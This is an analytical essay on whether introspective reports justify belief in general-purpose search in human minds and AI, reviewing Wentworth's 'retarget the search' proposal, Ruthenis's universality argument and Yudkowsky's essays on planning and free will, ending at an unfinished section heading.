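# Introspection as evidence for general-purpose search in AI alignment arguments

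## General-purpose search and the appeal to one's own mind

In writing on AI alignment, general-purpose search means a process that takes a goal from a wide class and returns a plan that achieves it. (AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers and users intend.) Several writers in the field hold that the human mind contains such a process, a single planner that people use for tasks as different as hosting a dinner party and pursuing a lawsuit. They expect AI systems to develop one too as training makes them more capable. If they are right, a capable AI contains a planner and a goal that it plans for, and someone with access to the system's internals might be able to replace the goal.

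Some arguments for this view rest on the mathematics of search algorithms, and others on how machine learning selects among possible programs. Still others rest on introspection, where a writer treats how his own thinking seems from the inside as evidence about how minds work. Writers often mix all three within a page, which makes it harder to see how much of the case depends on introspection.

### Searching for a route

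Suppose a driver wants the shortest road from Los Angeles to Seattle. A program could list every possible route, measure each one and keep the shortest, but the number of routes grows so quickly with the number of junctions that the program would never finish. Route-finding software uses cleverer methods, of which the best known is A* (pronounced "A star"). For every city *n* that the program has reached so far, it computes

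f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the best road found from Los Angeles to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The program extends its route from whichever city has the lowest total, and repeats this until Seattle itself has the lowest total.

Phoenix and Sacramento are about equally far from Los Angeles by road, roughly 370 and 385 miles. In a straight line, Phoenix is about 1,110 miles from Seattle and Sacramento about 600. The program adds the two distances for each city, getting 1,480 and 985, and continues from Sacramento because its total is lower. The whole drive to Seattle is less than 1,200 miles, so the program never follows the roads out of Phoenix.

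The straight-line estimate is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that narrows a search without examining every option. It comes from problem relaxation, a general trick in which a solver ignores some constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution to guide its search on the full problem. Here the program ignores the constraint that cars must stay on roads. Because no road is shorter than the straight line, the estimate never exceeds the true distance, and A* still finds the shortest route.

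In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth (johnswentworth) wrote that many people who doubted that AI systems would learn to search were picturing a crude process that generates complete plans at random and discards the bad ones. He defined a general-purpose search process as one that takes in a specification of a problem or goal, "from a fairly broad range", and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. This definition leaves open how the process works internally, and one checks whether it works by looking at the consequences of the plan. The process need not solve every problem, which would be computationally infeasible, and it does not include gathering information, updating beliefs or carrying out the plan.

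Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, gives a more formal version in *Value Formation*. His function has two inputs. One is a world model, meaning a system's internal representation of how its environment works. The other is a problem specification, a list of features of that model together with the values they should have. Put schematically,

plan = search(world model, goal)

and the output is the set of actions that would, according to the model, bring those features as close as possible to the desired values. The function runs on the model and never touches the world directly, so its plans are only as good as the model. A map that omits a closed bridge will yield a route across it.

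A search process is retargetable if it can pursue a different goal when only the goal input changes. For example, a retargetable route planner can switch from Seattle to Denver without being rewritten. Wentworth thinks this property is useful even to a system with one fixed aim, because good search breaks problems into smaller ones. A system planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can start by finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure if it accepts a new endpoint.

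Some readers thought the definition was too loose. Oliver Sourbut pointed out in the comments that it seems to admit the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which solves a wide class of problems without weighing any alternatives. He would reserve "search" for procedures that propose options and then evaluate them. His objection matters because Wentworth's definition describes inputs and outputs, while the most ambitious use of the idea requires a separate component that an engineer can locate.

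### Retargeting the search

That use appears in a slightly earlier post by Wentworth, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "just retarget the search". Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Wentworth argues that with very good interpretability tools, engineers could find an AI's internal search process and its internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. They could then align the AI by rewiring the search process so that the concept becomes its goal.

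The method is attractive because engineers would write the goal in directly. This would remove the problem of inner alignment, which is to make sure that the goal a system acquires in training is the one its trainers intended. Engineers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth himself recommends the method as a baseline but doubts that it is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

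The strategy makes two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that minds learning about the same world tend to form the same broad concepts, so the AI will have some usable concept of the intended target. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a later post, warns that these concepts might exist but be too fuzzy to aim at. The second assumption is that training produces a retargetable search process. Here Wentworth relies on *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) and its argument that training favours compact programs. That paper introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained system that itself searches for ways to meet some objective.

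Without such a process, engineers have nothing to find in the second step and no goal input to overwrite in the third. The system might work entirely by heuristics with its old aims built in, or its decisions might come from shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes shards in people as context-activated influences on decisions. In either case, the "goal" is spread across the whole network.

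The strategy can also fail on a system that does search. In the comment thread under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, observed that a model with 10^15 operations to spend cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and pick the best. Most of the intelligence would then lie in whatever generated those plans, and an engineer who changed the final criterion would only be choosing differently among plans made for the old goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle serve other goals, but its rules for judging a position and its table of solved endgames are both designed for winning. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible would have to rebuild both.

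Wentworth replied that problem relaxation can generate heuristics for whatever goal the system is given, and that many heuristics depend far more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with nearly any road trip. He said he would replace only the goal of the outermost search and leave alone the many small searches the system runs on subproblems. Shah granted that a learned system could be built this way and that he saw no strong reason for the strategy to fail on it, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training domains.

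Wentworth writes that if his post's assumptions are false, other alignment schemes would probably have problems too, and perhaps the system would not be very dangerous. The second claim depends on the disputed premise that dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search.

Shah asked whether someone with perfect tools for reading and editing a human brain could easily retarget an adult, and said he expected not. Wentworth answered "basically 'yes'" and supported this by listing things that a man who helps run LessWrong had done in his job, including finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas, building a prototype office and moderating online debates. From this point on, the argument about machines relies on a claim about people, though Wentworth conceded that most people run on stored habits most of the time and seldom use general-purpose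 search much.

### Six claims

The case for general-purpose search contains at least six separate claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

- *Range*: people can solve a very wide variety of problems, including new ones. The man on Wentworth's list did most of those jobs only once, and did them decently.
- *Retargetability*: a planner can pursue a different goal when only the goal input changes. An event organiser who has spent the morning on a wedding can turn to a funeral in the afternoon without learning to plan again.
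- *Single mechanism*: one reusable process does the planning for all these problems. Whatever worked out where to put thirteen guests also worked out how to get the books through customs.
- *Goal-neutrality*: this process and its heuristics work the same way whatever the goal, and values stay outside it. A busy person looks for a gap in her calendar first, whether she wants to fit in a workout or a holiday.
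- *Coherence*: capable minds tend toward choices that fit one consistent set of preferences. Someone who would rather be a nurse than a teacher, and a teacher than a clerk, will not give up nursing to be a clerk.
- *Carry-over*: what holds of human reasoning will hold of trained AI systems. If people plan with one reusable process, a neural network trained on varied enough tasks will end up with one as well.

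A wide range of abilities does not establish a single mechanism, though Wentworth's list makes that inference easy. A large collection of specialised skills could also cover many jobs, as the residents of a town do. Retargetability is similarly ambiguous. A whole person can take on a new task, but retargeting the search requires a part inside the system that can do so and that keeps working when cut off from its old goal. If the part's heuristics have the old goal built in, as Stockfish's do, the part is not goal-neutral and loses most of its competence when separated from that goal. Coherence matters because the strategy assumes a single outermost goal to replace.

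The strategy would work on an AI with the right structure even if people planned in an entirely different way. Facts about human minds are relevant to it only through carry-over, so weak support for carry-over weakens every argument that rests on the human case. The following sections test the six claims one by one.

### Four uses of one's own mind

Writers on this subject bring their own minds in as evidence in four ways, and these deserve different degrees of trust.

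Wentworth sets out the steps a person takes in planning a trip to the grocery store, though he adds that most of the reasoning happens below consciousness. Such statements are process reports, which describe how someone arrived at a choice rather than the choice itself.

A writer may also treat the fact that he has found no limit to what he can think as evidence. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis writes that "We can imagine and model any mathematical object" and argues from this that human intelligence is universal, limited in memory and speed but not in the kinds of things it can think about.

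The writer may also report wanting to be consistent. He notices that he dislikes switching back and forth between careers or prospective spouses, and wants to work out what he values and stick to it. From this he infers that capable minds in general are drawn toward coherence.

Finally, a writer may describe what other people do in the first person plural. After his list of jobs, Wentworth concludes that people clearly have a retargetable search process, and that ["we do in fact retarget it on different tasks all the time"](S5). His evidence is the record of one man's work, which Wentworth knew about as a user of the website and which anyone else could have checked in the same way. The "we" makes his conclusion sound as if it came from introspection.

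Reports of one's own thought processes, the sense of having no limits, and the wish to be consistent are all introspective evidence. The record of how other people behave is ordinary observation, even when it is phrased in the first person, so distrust of introspection is no reason to reject it.

The test for each argument is to delete its first-person premise and see what still follows. Wentworth's remark that "we retarget it all the time" loses very little. It becomes "people take on very different tasks and carry them out", which is still good evidence that people have a wide range and that a whole person can be retargeted. But the revised remark doesn't show that a single process did all those tasks. A reader who felt sure of that was probably relying on their own experience of planning. Showing that there is a single process would require other evidence, such as brain scans or experiments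 in which the goal changes and everything else stays fixed.

Deleting a premise about how thinking feels does not refute the conclusion, which may be true for other reasons. The test also allows the use of people's reports about their own thoughts. If a hundred people describe their planning in the same way, a psychologist can record that and compare it with what they do. The test rules out only the inference from how one's own thinking seems to how thinking works, when it is made without any such comparison.

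## Reports of one's own planning

In his August 2022 post, Wentworth supports his picture of human planning with two examples. The first, a list of jobs his colleague did, records behaviour and supports the claim that people can do a wide range of things. The second sets out the mental steps of planning a trip to the grocery store, and his claim about how people plan depends on it.

### The shopping trip

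The planner first considers that there are a dozen stores in different places. One will probably be near wherever he happens to be, so he can choose the store later. His calendar is nearly full, so he looks for a free slot early in the planning, then picks a store close to whatever he is doing before or after it. When he remembers that frozen food has to go straight into a freezer, he moves the trip to the end of a day, when he will be going home anyway. Wentworth calls time a taut constraint, because it rules out most options, and location a slack one, because it rules out few. The planner never lists complete trips, and he leaves details such as the exact route for later.

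Wentworth tells this story to counter the crude picture of search as generating plans and discarding the bad ones, which LessWrong users call "babble and prune". He writes that people mostly don't plan this way.

His shopping trip example is mainly a reconstruction, with a few observations in it. He describes what typical reasoning "might involve", not a particular trip. He also says this reasoning happens "mostly at the subconscious level", so by his own account the planner is unaware of most of the steps. A planner could notice opening the calendar, the late thought about the freezer, and the hour he settled on. The reasons connecting these, such as considering time first because time is tight, are inferred.

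A planner's reconstruction of how he planned a shopping trip can be correct, but other processes would leave the same visible steps. He may shop every Thursday on his way home and open the calendar only to check that Thursday is free, or he may remember three earlier trips and repeat the one that went best. If asked afterwards how he decided, he might well give Wentworth's tidy sequence in either case. Changing his circumstances would distinguish these processes better than asking him. In a week when his calendar is empty and only one store is open, a planner who starts from the tightest constraint should start with the store, while one with a Thursday habit would still look up Thursday.

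Wentworth's claim that people mostly don't babble has a similar weakness. If most of the process is hidden, people who don't notice themselves babbling can't conclude that they didn't. Leon Lang commented that when a website lists the stores that are open, the user enumerates nothing, but the computer may have gone through every store in its database. Lang also recalled the chess champion Magnus Carlsen saying in an interview that he sometimes searches fairly exhaustively and finds it effortful.

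Wentworth answered that babbling is fine for a small subproblem but becomes hopeless as a problem gains dimensions, and that most of the work lies in breaking the big problem into small ones. This answer doesn't rely on how planning feels, and anyone can check it by counting the possible solutions.

### Counting the options

Suppose the week has 84 possible shopping hours (12 a day) and there are 12 stores, with 5 possible routes to each. A complete plan consists of an hour, a store and a route, so there are 84 × 12 × 5 = 5,040 plans. A pure babbler would have to check them all to be sure of finding the best one.

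Instead, the planner relaxes the problem by ignoring stores, routes and frozen food and asking only which hours are free. If only six hours are free, he can rule out the other 78 and every plan that used them. Then he adds the other constraints back one at a time.

| Question | Items checked | Complete plans left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 5,040 |
| Which hours are free? | 84 | 360 |
| After which free hours does he go home? | 6 | 120 |
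| Which store is nearest, for each of the two hours left? | 24 | 10 |
| Which route and hour are best? | 10 | 1 |

The planner has made 124 checks, about a fortieth as many as the babbler. Each new feature of the plan adds to the planner's work but multiplies the babbler's. For example, adding a choice among ten shopping lists would raise the number of complete plans to 50,400, while the planner would need only ten more checks.

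This works because the choices hardly affect one another. If every store near him were closed during both remaining hours, he would have to start again, and in a problem with many such clashes, the restarts would cancel the saving.

The steps in the table also differ in how likely they are to rule out a good option. Ignoring constraints can only add solutions, so an hour that fails the relaxed problem because he is busy must also fail the full one, and he can safely cross it out. Keeping only the nearest store is riskier, because a store slightly further away might have a much faster road to it.

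Wentworth applies the same method to a maze. If the explorer ignores the walls, the shortest path from any point to the exit is a straight line. The explorer can use the length of that line to decide which passage to try first, much as the route planner preferred Sacramento to Phoenix. Suppose every path in a maze has ten forks with two openings each. There are 2^10 = 1,024 complete paths, but measuring both openings at each fork takes only 20 measurements, assuming the nearer opening is always the right one. In a real maze, a passage can run to within a metre of the exit and stop at a wall, and then the explorer has to turn back.

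The same method produced a useful heuristic for both shopping and mazes, which have little in common. Wentworth calls this an existence proof of general methods for generating heuristics. The proof does not depend on any premise about his own mind. Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier written a post arguing that training does not select for inner search, commented that such methods were a strong reason to expect trained systems to contain something like A*. He was persuaded by a fact about algorithms, which would hold even if Wentworth had left out the shopping trip.

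Whether people use the recipe is a separate question. Lang doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because the solver must already have some sense of which constraints to drop. The planner in the table starts with time because the example made him busy. If he had started by choosing the store nearest his house, he would have cut 5,040 plans to 420, but that store might be across town from everything he does in his six free hours. Choosing which constraints to keep requires knowledge of that person's week, which the recipe doesn't supply. A mind might have one procedure for relaxing problems and a lot of local knowledge, or only the local knowledge, and an observer would find the two hard to tell apart on familiar errands.

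Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter, suggested telling these types of solver apart by testing whether a system can generate a new heuristic for a new task or only reuses a few it already has. He had AI systems in mind, but the same test would suit people.

### Algorithms modelled on people

Alex Turner (TurnTrout), one of the main writers on shard theory, asked Wentworth why he did not call his process "general-purpose planning". The word "search" made Turner think of A* and other textbook algorithms. Wentworth replied that he wanted readers to think of those algorithms, because they aren't babble and prune either and he expected the human algorithm to differ from babble and prune in similar ways. He thought this made sense because people invent algorithms like A* by thinking about how a human would solve the problem better, then writing a program that does something more like that. Turner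 wrote back that he was again confused about what the post was arguing.

Wentworth claims that the inventors of A* copied it from human planning, and he infers that A* is therefore evidence about human planning. The historical claim is plausible, although he cites no inventor's account to support it, but the inference is much weaker than it sounds.

Inventors take what they find useful from a model and add whatever their materials require. Early aircraft designers studied birds but used propellers. The inventors of A* could have taken from people the idea of favouring roads that lead in roughly the right direction. The program also keeps a running total for every city it has reached and always continues from the city with the lowest total. A computer can do this for a million cities, but a person planning a drive with a map is not aware of doing it for even fifty.

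The success of A* also tests its mathematics, not the introspection behind it. The program finds the shortest route because a straight line is never longer than a road, and that proof would hold however its inventor came up with the idea. Finding more correct routes from Los Angeles to Seattle would therefore provide no data about brains.

A method that people report using is more likely to be the one their brains use if it solves the problem. But this only makes the method a candidate. To get stronger evidence, a researcher would have to compare the method's specific mistakes and delays with those of people solving the same problems.

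### Whether heuristics depend on the goal

Wentworth claims that heuristics depend far more on the environment than on the objective. He needs this claim to argue for goal-neutrality, because a general way of making heuristics is not enough to establish it. His examples are straight-line distance, which is useful for planning nearly any road trip, and looking for a gap in the calendar, which helps a busy person plan almost anything but is less useful to someone with plenty of time.

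He gives two explanations. The first is that all problems in an environment share stable constraints, including the laws of physics, human laws, and a person's money and speed of movement. Very different goals also often require the same intermediate resources, a pattern called instrumental convergence, so the same few constraints usually limit them. The second is natural abstraction. Distant parts of the world affect each other mostly through a few summary quantities, so controlling those quantities helps with many goals.

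Both of Wentworth's examples vary the goal within a narrow family. Straight-line distance works for any destination because the destination is an input to the formula, so a planner switching from Seattle to Denver just measures to a different point. It is nearly useless if the driver wants the prettiest road instead of the shortest. Lang includes the same restriction when summarizing the post, writing that heuristics are independent of the goal "at least for similar types of goals". Wentworth also remarks that distance is not much help in moderating online debates.

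A further problem with the calendar example is that a busy man's calendar consists largely of things he has decided to do, whereas the walls of a maze don't depend on what the explorer wants. The calendar leaves him six free hours for groceries, but if his daughter fell ill, he would cancel his other plans and have all 84. The time constraint therefore depends on how much the new goal matters compared with his existing ones. The heuristic in this example already includes the planner's values, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that values stay outside the planning process.

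The chess engine is the clearest case against Wentworth because its goal can change while its environment (the board, pieces and legal moves) stays the same. If Stockfish has to keep its pawns instead of winning, its rules for judging a position no longer help. The commenter who raised the example under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* thought that finding new rules would probably take a whole new learning process.

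Wentworth could answer that relaxation will generate heuristics for the pawn game too, such as ignoring half of the opponent's pieces and seeing which pawns are still under attack. The commenter's deeper objection was that losing specialised heuristics slows a program greatly. He thought that they multiply its speed, so that general methods "just can't compete". For example, if three such heuristics each make the search ten times faster, a program that loses all three becomes a thousand times slower. A planner can therefore be retargetable in principle and still lose most of its ability when someone retargets it.

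Others in the thread replied that narrow systems of this kind would not be the dangerous ones, and that a system trained on enough different tasks would acquire methods that carry over to new tasks. The commenter answered the second point by writing that humans are general, yet far better at pursuing status than at constructing large cubes of iron. The reply was that a system with a substituted goal might well pursue it inefficiently, but still well enough.

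Anyone can check the observation about status and iron cubes by watching what people do, which makes it more useful here than the shopping trip. It suggests that people are not equally skilled at pursuing every goal, but it doesn't show why. People have practised seeking status since childhood, and few care about iron cubes. A single goal-neutral planner would show the same gap if it knew more about gaining status and had more reason to try. To test goal-neutrality, an experimenter would have to hold knowledge, practice and motivation constant while changing the goal.

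### The feeling that one could do otherwise

Eliezer Yudkowsky connected planning algorithms with inner experience on LessWrong before Wentworth did. His essay *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) uses a planning algorithm to explain why people feel that they could have acted differently even if physics determines everything they do.

He starts from a simple AI planner. A programmer gives it a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions that turn one state into another. The program labels a state "reachable" if it has found a way to get there from the start. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley reachable too. Once it labels the goal reachable, it has a plan. It has to treat its basic actions as reachable from the outset, since otherwise it would have nothing to build plans from.

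Yudkowsky then writes that the brain has a planning algorithm, instinctive and not learned in school, which also keeps track of reachable states. From the inside, the label "reachable" feels like being able to go there at any time. "I could jump off that cliff" means that a known action would lead to that outcome if the person wanted it, which can be true even if their brain will never choose to jump. To make a choice, the algorithm has to work out what would follow from several actions, and until it finishes, the person doesn't know which one they will take.

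He does not think human planners list every possible plan. He gives a puzzle with three boards, each with one square missing and 24 left, where the solver has to cover one board with twelve dominoes. If the solver colours the squares alternately grey and yellow, each domino must cover one of each colour. Only the third board has equal numbers of the two, so the solver can rule out the others without placing a domino. Like the calendar step in the shopping trip, this removes a whole class of plans at once. One advantage of the puzzle is that readers can check the reasoning on paper, whatever they think about where the idea came from.

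Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, objected in the comments that people feel they could do things no sensible algorithm would consider, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. Clever algorithms list few options, so if "could" referred to the options an algorithm lists, a person with a slow, exhaustive algorithm would have more possible choices than a person with a fast one. Aaronson suggested that Yudkowsky refer to an internal space of states instead of an algorithm that searches it.

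Yudkowsky can partly avoid this problem, because his planner labels basic actions as reachable without evaluating them. But the feeling then shows only that the brain represents actions as available. Many processes could use such a representation, including a collection of habits that each generate a candidate action in certain situations.

A few months earlier, in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008), Yudkowsky had discussed how little such feelings reveal. He imagines a factory that sorts blue eggs, or "bleggs", from red cubes, or "rubes", which differ in colour, shape, texture, whether they glow, and which metal they contain. One neural network uses ten links to connect every property directly to every other. A second uses five links to connect each property to a central unit that stands for "blegg". With a hundred properties, the first would need 4,950 links and the second 100,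 and Yudkowsky considers the second far more plausible as a rough model of the brain.

Once all five properties are fixed, no unit in the first network can still vary, but the central unit in the second can. Yudkowsky suggests that a mind built like the second network would go on wondering whether the object was really a blegg. He thinks people are in the same position when they know Pluto's size and orbit but still argue over whether it is really a planet. They don't see a central unit, however, because introspection gives no direct access to the structure of a network. He says this is why the ancient Greeks did not invent computational neuroscience.

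The two essays are compatible, although one infers a planner from a feeling and the other denies that feelings reveal their causes. LessWrong Wiki's *Free will* entry lists the essay on bleggs as preparation for solving the free-will problem, so its editors saw no conflict. The method that links the essays, which Yudkowsky describes in *Dissolving the Question*, is to explain why people find a question compelling instead of arguing for each answer. A theorist uses computer science to propose a mechanism, then asks what it would be like to be a mind that ran it, without having to observe the mechanism by introspection.

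The essays are compatible as long as the feeling counts only as something to explain. It then works like any other data. For two candidate algorithms A and B and a feeling F,

P(A | F) / P(B | F) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(F | A) / P(F | B)]

The last ratio compares how likely the feeling is under each algorithm. In the factory, we would expect a leftover question from the second network but not from the first, so the feeling is evidence for the second. In the free-will case, we would expect the feeling of being able to do otherwise both from a planner that searches and from a set of habits that draws on the same list of available actions. The ratio is therefore close to one, and the feeling barely changes the odds between them.

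In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky asserts that the brain has a planning algorithm and then shows how well the feeling of could-ness fits it. This is weak evidence that people have a planner, because nobody has checked whether other algorithms fit the feeling equally well. *How some algorithms feel from inside*, a LessWrong post that pairs feelings with algorithms, shows how easy it is to find alternatives. It describes liking and disliking as what feedback control feels like, then suggests that value could instead be what a prediction machine feels like. It also attributes the feeling of free will to an "action-chooser", a term broad enough to cover nearly any mechanism that selects behaviour.

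McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005) proposed an earlier version of Yudkowsky's idea, with a more careful account of what a person can observe. McCarthy attributed the sensation of free will partly to people's ability to introspect on one stage of choosing, when the mind has identified its options. On this account, a person can notice which options he has but can't necessarily see how his mind produced them or picked one. In the shopping example, the planner could notice that Thursday evening and Saturday morning had both occurred to him, but not that they did so because his mind had dropped every constraint except time.

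## Universal reasoning and the wish to be consistent

On McCarthy's account, people can observe some of their thoughts but not the machinery that produces them. Thane Ruthenis starts from those observable thoughts, and he relies on self-observation more openly than the other writers in this debate. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he argues from what people can think about to the claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Much of his pessimism follows from that claim. If systems with general intelligence work differently from those without it, researchers who practise on weaker AI systems will learn techniques that fail on stronger ones.

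### From any object to any problem

The argument has six steps.

1. People can imagine and model any mathematical object. When an object has too many parts to hold in mind, they group the parts and think about the group instead, so that a mass of traders becomes a market.
2. Mathematics can describe everything in the world, because complicated things consist of simpler ones that follow rules.
3. People can therefore understand any system and solve problems in any environment. Some systems are too large for one head, but Ruthenis treats this as a shortage of memory and speed, which pen and paper can partly make up.
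4. Any mind living in a world larger than itself needs the same ability. It has to summarise the world, and it can't know in advance what the next useful summary will look like, since particles, cells and governments follow quite different rules.
5. The ability is all-or-nothing, like Turing-completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
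6. Every use of the ability needs a goal. Ruthenis compares reasoning without one to a query on an empty string.

The first three steps make the range claim in its strongest form, but they assume without argument that being able to model something is enough to solve problems with that model. The rules of chess fit on a page and are a complete model of the game, yet most people who know them play badly. The steps also don't show that one process does all the modelling.

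The sixth step is close to true by definition, because a procedure that takes a goal as an input can't run without one. But this doesn't settle whether human reasoning is such a procedure. For example, someone who sees the post piling up next door may conclude that the neighbours are away without having wanted to know.

### What "any object" covers

Taken literally, the first step is false. One could put all the finite descriptions in any fixed notation into a numbered list, but no such list can contain every real number, so most real numbers have no description. Ruthenis presumably means objects that a computer could handle, since Turing-completeness concerns only those.

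Read that way, part of the premise needs no introspection. Anyone who can follow simple written instructions can carry out any computer program by hand, given enough paper and time. One reader objected that conscious thought can reliably follow only tens of steps, though written notes help with that. The larger problem is that carrying out a program is different from understanding what it computes. A clerk could work through a weather-forecasting program line by line without learning why it will rain. Ruthenis's argument requires that people be able to understand any object, and his main evidence is the observation that "we" can.

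People can sometimes understand things they can't picture. The online note *general intelligence is not that definite* gives the example of a four-dimensional cube hung from a corner and sliced horizontally through the middle. Hardly anyone can visualise the slice, but a student can work out its shape by labelling the cube's corners with strings of four 0s and 1s, starting from 0000 at the top. The slice passes through the six corners with exactly two 1s (0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 and 1100), which form the corners of an octahedron.

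The example supports Ruthenis, because people can work out things they can't picture. But the student solved the problem with coordinates, which took mathematicians a long time to invent and which she learned at school, so her success is evidence of what a brain can do with methods that other people developed.

### Gaps that a mind could not see

If there are thoughts that no human brain can form, a person who reviewed everything he could think about would not notice them missing, because noticing a particular missing thought would require having it. His thinking would feel unlimited whether or not it was, so the feeling is very weak evidence that it is.

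Some gaps show up indirectly. A colour-blind man learns about his gap when other people see a number in a pattern of dots and he doesn't. If the whole species had the same gap, nobody could point it out, and people could discover it only by failing to make sense of something in the world.

Ruthenis takes up this possibility when a reader asks what he would expect to observe if there were no sharp threshold of generality. He answers that animals would differ more in their abilities, people would be worse at applying skills in new areas, and some regular processes would be permanently beyond human understanding. His reply relies on the record of science, which anyone can examine, instead of the feeling of having no limits.

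The reader thought the record had a simpler explanation. Anything that works reliably does so through lawful mechanisms, which patient study should gradually uncover whether or not there is a threshold. The universe was at first as incomprehensible to people as to other species, and accumulated work changed that. Ruthenis agreed that the mechanisms are lawful but said that few systems can exploit this. A pocket calculator, for example, will never discover a new branch of physics. The reader answered that calculators fail because they have too little memory and no way to learn, without any need for a further property called general intelligence to explain it.

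Ruthenis's prediction is also hard to test, because a permanent mystery looks the same as a problem that hasn't been solved yet. In 1600 nobody could explain why children resemble their parents, and a scholar who declared heredity beyond human understanding would have been wrong. Anyone who proposes a permanent mystery today will be told that science just hasn't explained it yet. Science's long run of successes is good evidence that humans can understand a wide range of things, but minds with limits could have had the same successes if they had good tools.

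### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public over whether human generality is an illusion. Yann LeCun, then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. In remarks quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he said people are general only across the problems they can imagine, and that there are many others they can't imagine.

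Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also argued that human brains are approximately Turing machines, the idealised computers that define what is computable.

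LeCun and three co-authors answered a few weeks later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence in Hassabis's sense to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They deny that people have either. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they don't think is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They add that people feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots".

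People can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. A rule that takes 60 yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no has to cover 2^60 combinations, about a billion billion. There are 2^(2^60) such rules, and nearly all of them are impossible to learn, because they have no description much shorter than the full table of answers. But these rules also have no pattern, and Ruthenis claims in the fourth step that the world people live in is full of patterns. The count refutes the claim about "any object" for a mind with limited resources, though people may still be able to learn every rule that has a short description.

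Chess settles less than either LeCun or Hassabis suggests. LeCun said that people "suck" at it because they can't hold enough of the tree of possible moves in memory, and Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards. Ruthenis could accept all of this and attribute it to limited memory and speed. Hassabis found it more remarkable that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, along with science and the Boeing 747. But people designed chess for people to play, so its invention is weak evidence about problems outside human reach. The aircraft is better evidence, because the physics of flight wasn't designed to suit human abilities. But thousands of engineers built it using a century of recorded knowledge, and its success doesn't show whether any of them had a single universal planner.

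### How cheap universality is

The reader who pressed Ruthenis about thresholds also objected that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Rule 110, for example, is a program that acts on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless the cell and both its neighbours are black, in which case it turns white. With a suitable starting row, this rule can carry out any computation, yet no one thinks it is intelligent. If cognition resembles computation in this respect, the threshold of generality may lie far below human beings, with everything interesting happening above it.

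Ruthenis replied that he had always meant more than Turing-completeness. He argues that a universally capable system needs both a way to construct arbitrary mathematical objects and a planner that can take in and use any of them. He places general intelligence in the planner and says it is all-or-nothing because it requires Turing-completeness, which is itself all-or-nothing.

To illustrate such a planner, Ruthenis imagines a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. He expects her to win easily, and not mainly by playing games in her head. She could notice that of the eight winning lines, four pass through the centre square, three through each corner and two through each side square. She could then tell that the centre is a good first move before trying any. By contrast, an animal learns whether a new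 fruit is good by eating it.

The prediction that she would win is about behaviour and is surely right, but the account of how she would do it is a process report about an imaginary person. She has also forgotten only one game. She still knows how to count, what a rule is and why blocking an opponent helps, so her success after an hour of thought could come from either a special planning algorithm or a large stock of learned methods. The reader made a similar point about animals: nobody can explain a game to them because they have no language. He thought language and culture were enough to explain the gap between people and other species. One reply was that if animals already had the necessary planning machinery, many more species should have developed a culture like that of early humans.

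The inheritance claim is even weaker. A property can depend on something all-or-nothing and still come in degrees. A radio has to be switched on to work, for example, but its reception can be good or bad. If Ruthenis insists that his planner accepts every object, and that "every" has no degrees, then the threshold describes an ideal person with unlimited paper and time, and we can no longer use it to predict what actual people or machines will do when they cross it. Another commenter accepted that universality is binary but expected learned heuristics to reach it by steadily becoming more general, with no jump in ability.

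Ruthenis allows that a newly formed general planner might have few resources and leave nearly everything to heuristics, and he has said he could grant that animals already have the algorithm and run it on poorer content. These concessions make his view more plausible, but they leave little for the threshold to explain. If a system can cross the threshold without any visible change, nobody can tell from the outside that the threshold exists.

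The reader also pointed out that computers have been Turing-complete for decades and that programmers have long combined them with planning algorithms. He cited AIXI, a theoretical design that plans with every computable model of its environment. Practical approximations to it have brought much smaller gains than other improvements, so he concluded that most progress comes from accumulating good concepts and heuristics. Ruthenis answered that general intelligence is the algorithm that finds those improvements. The note on the four-dimensional cube disputes that any single algorithm does this. On its account, thinkers find and use good components for thinking, and they find them through a growing collection of techniques, including new words, scientific methods and the questions a mathematician asks about a failed proof. The note admits that being good at things seems to have a certain unity,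 which its account has trouble explaining.

### The planner as the self

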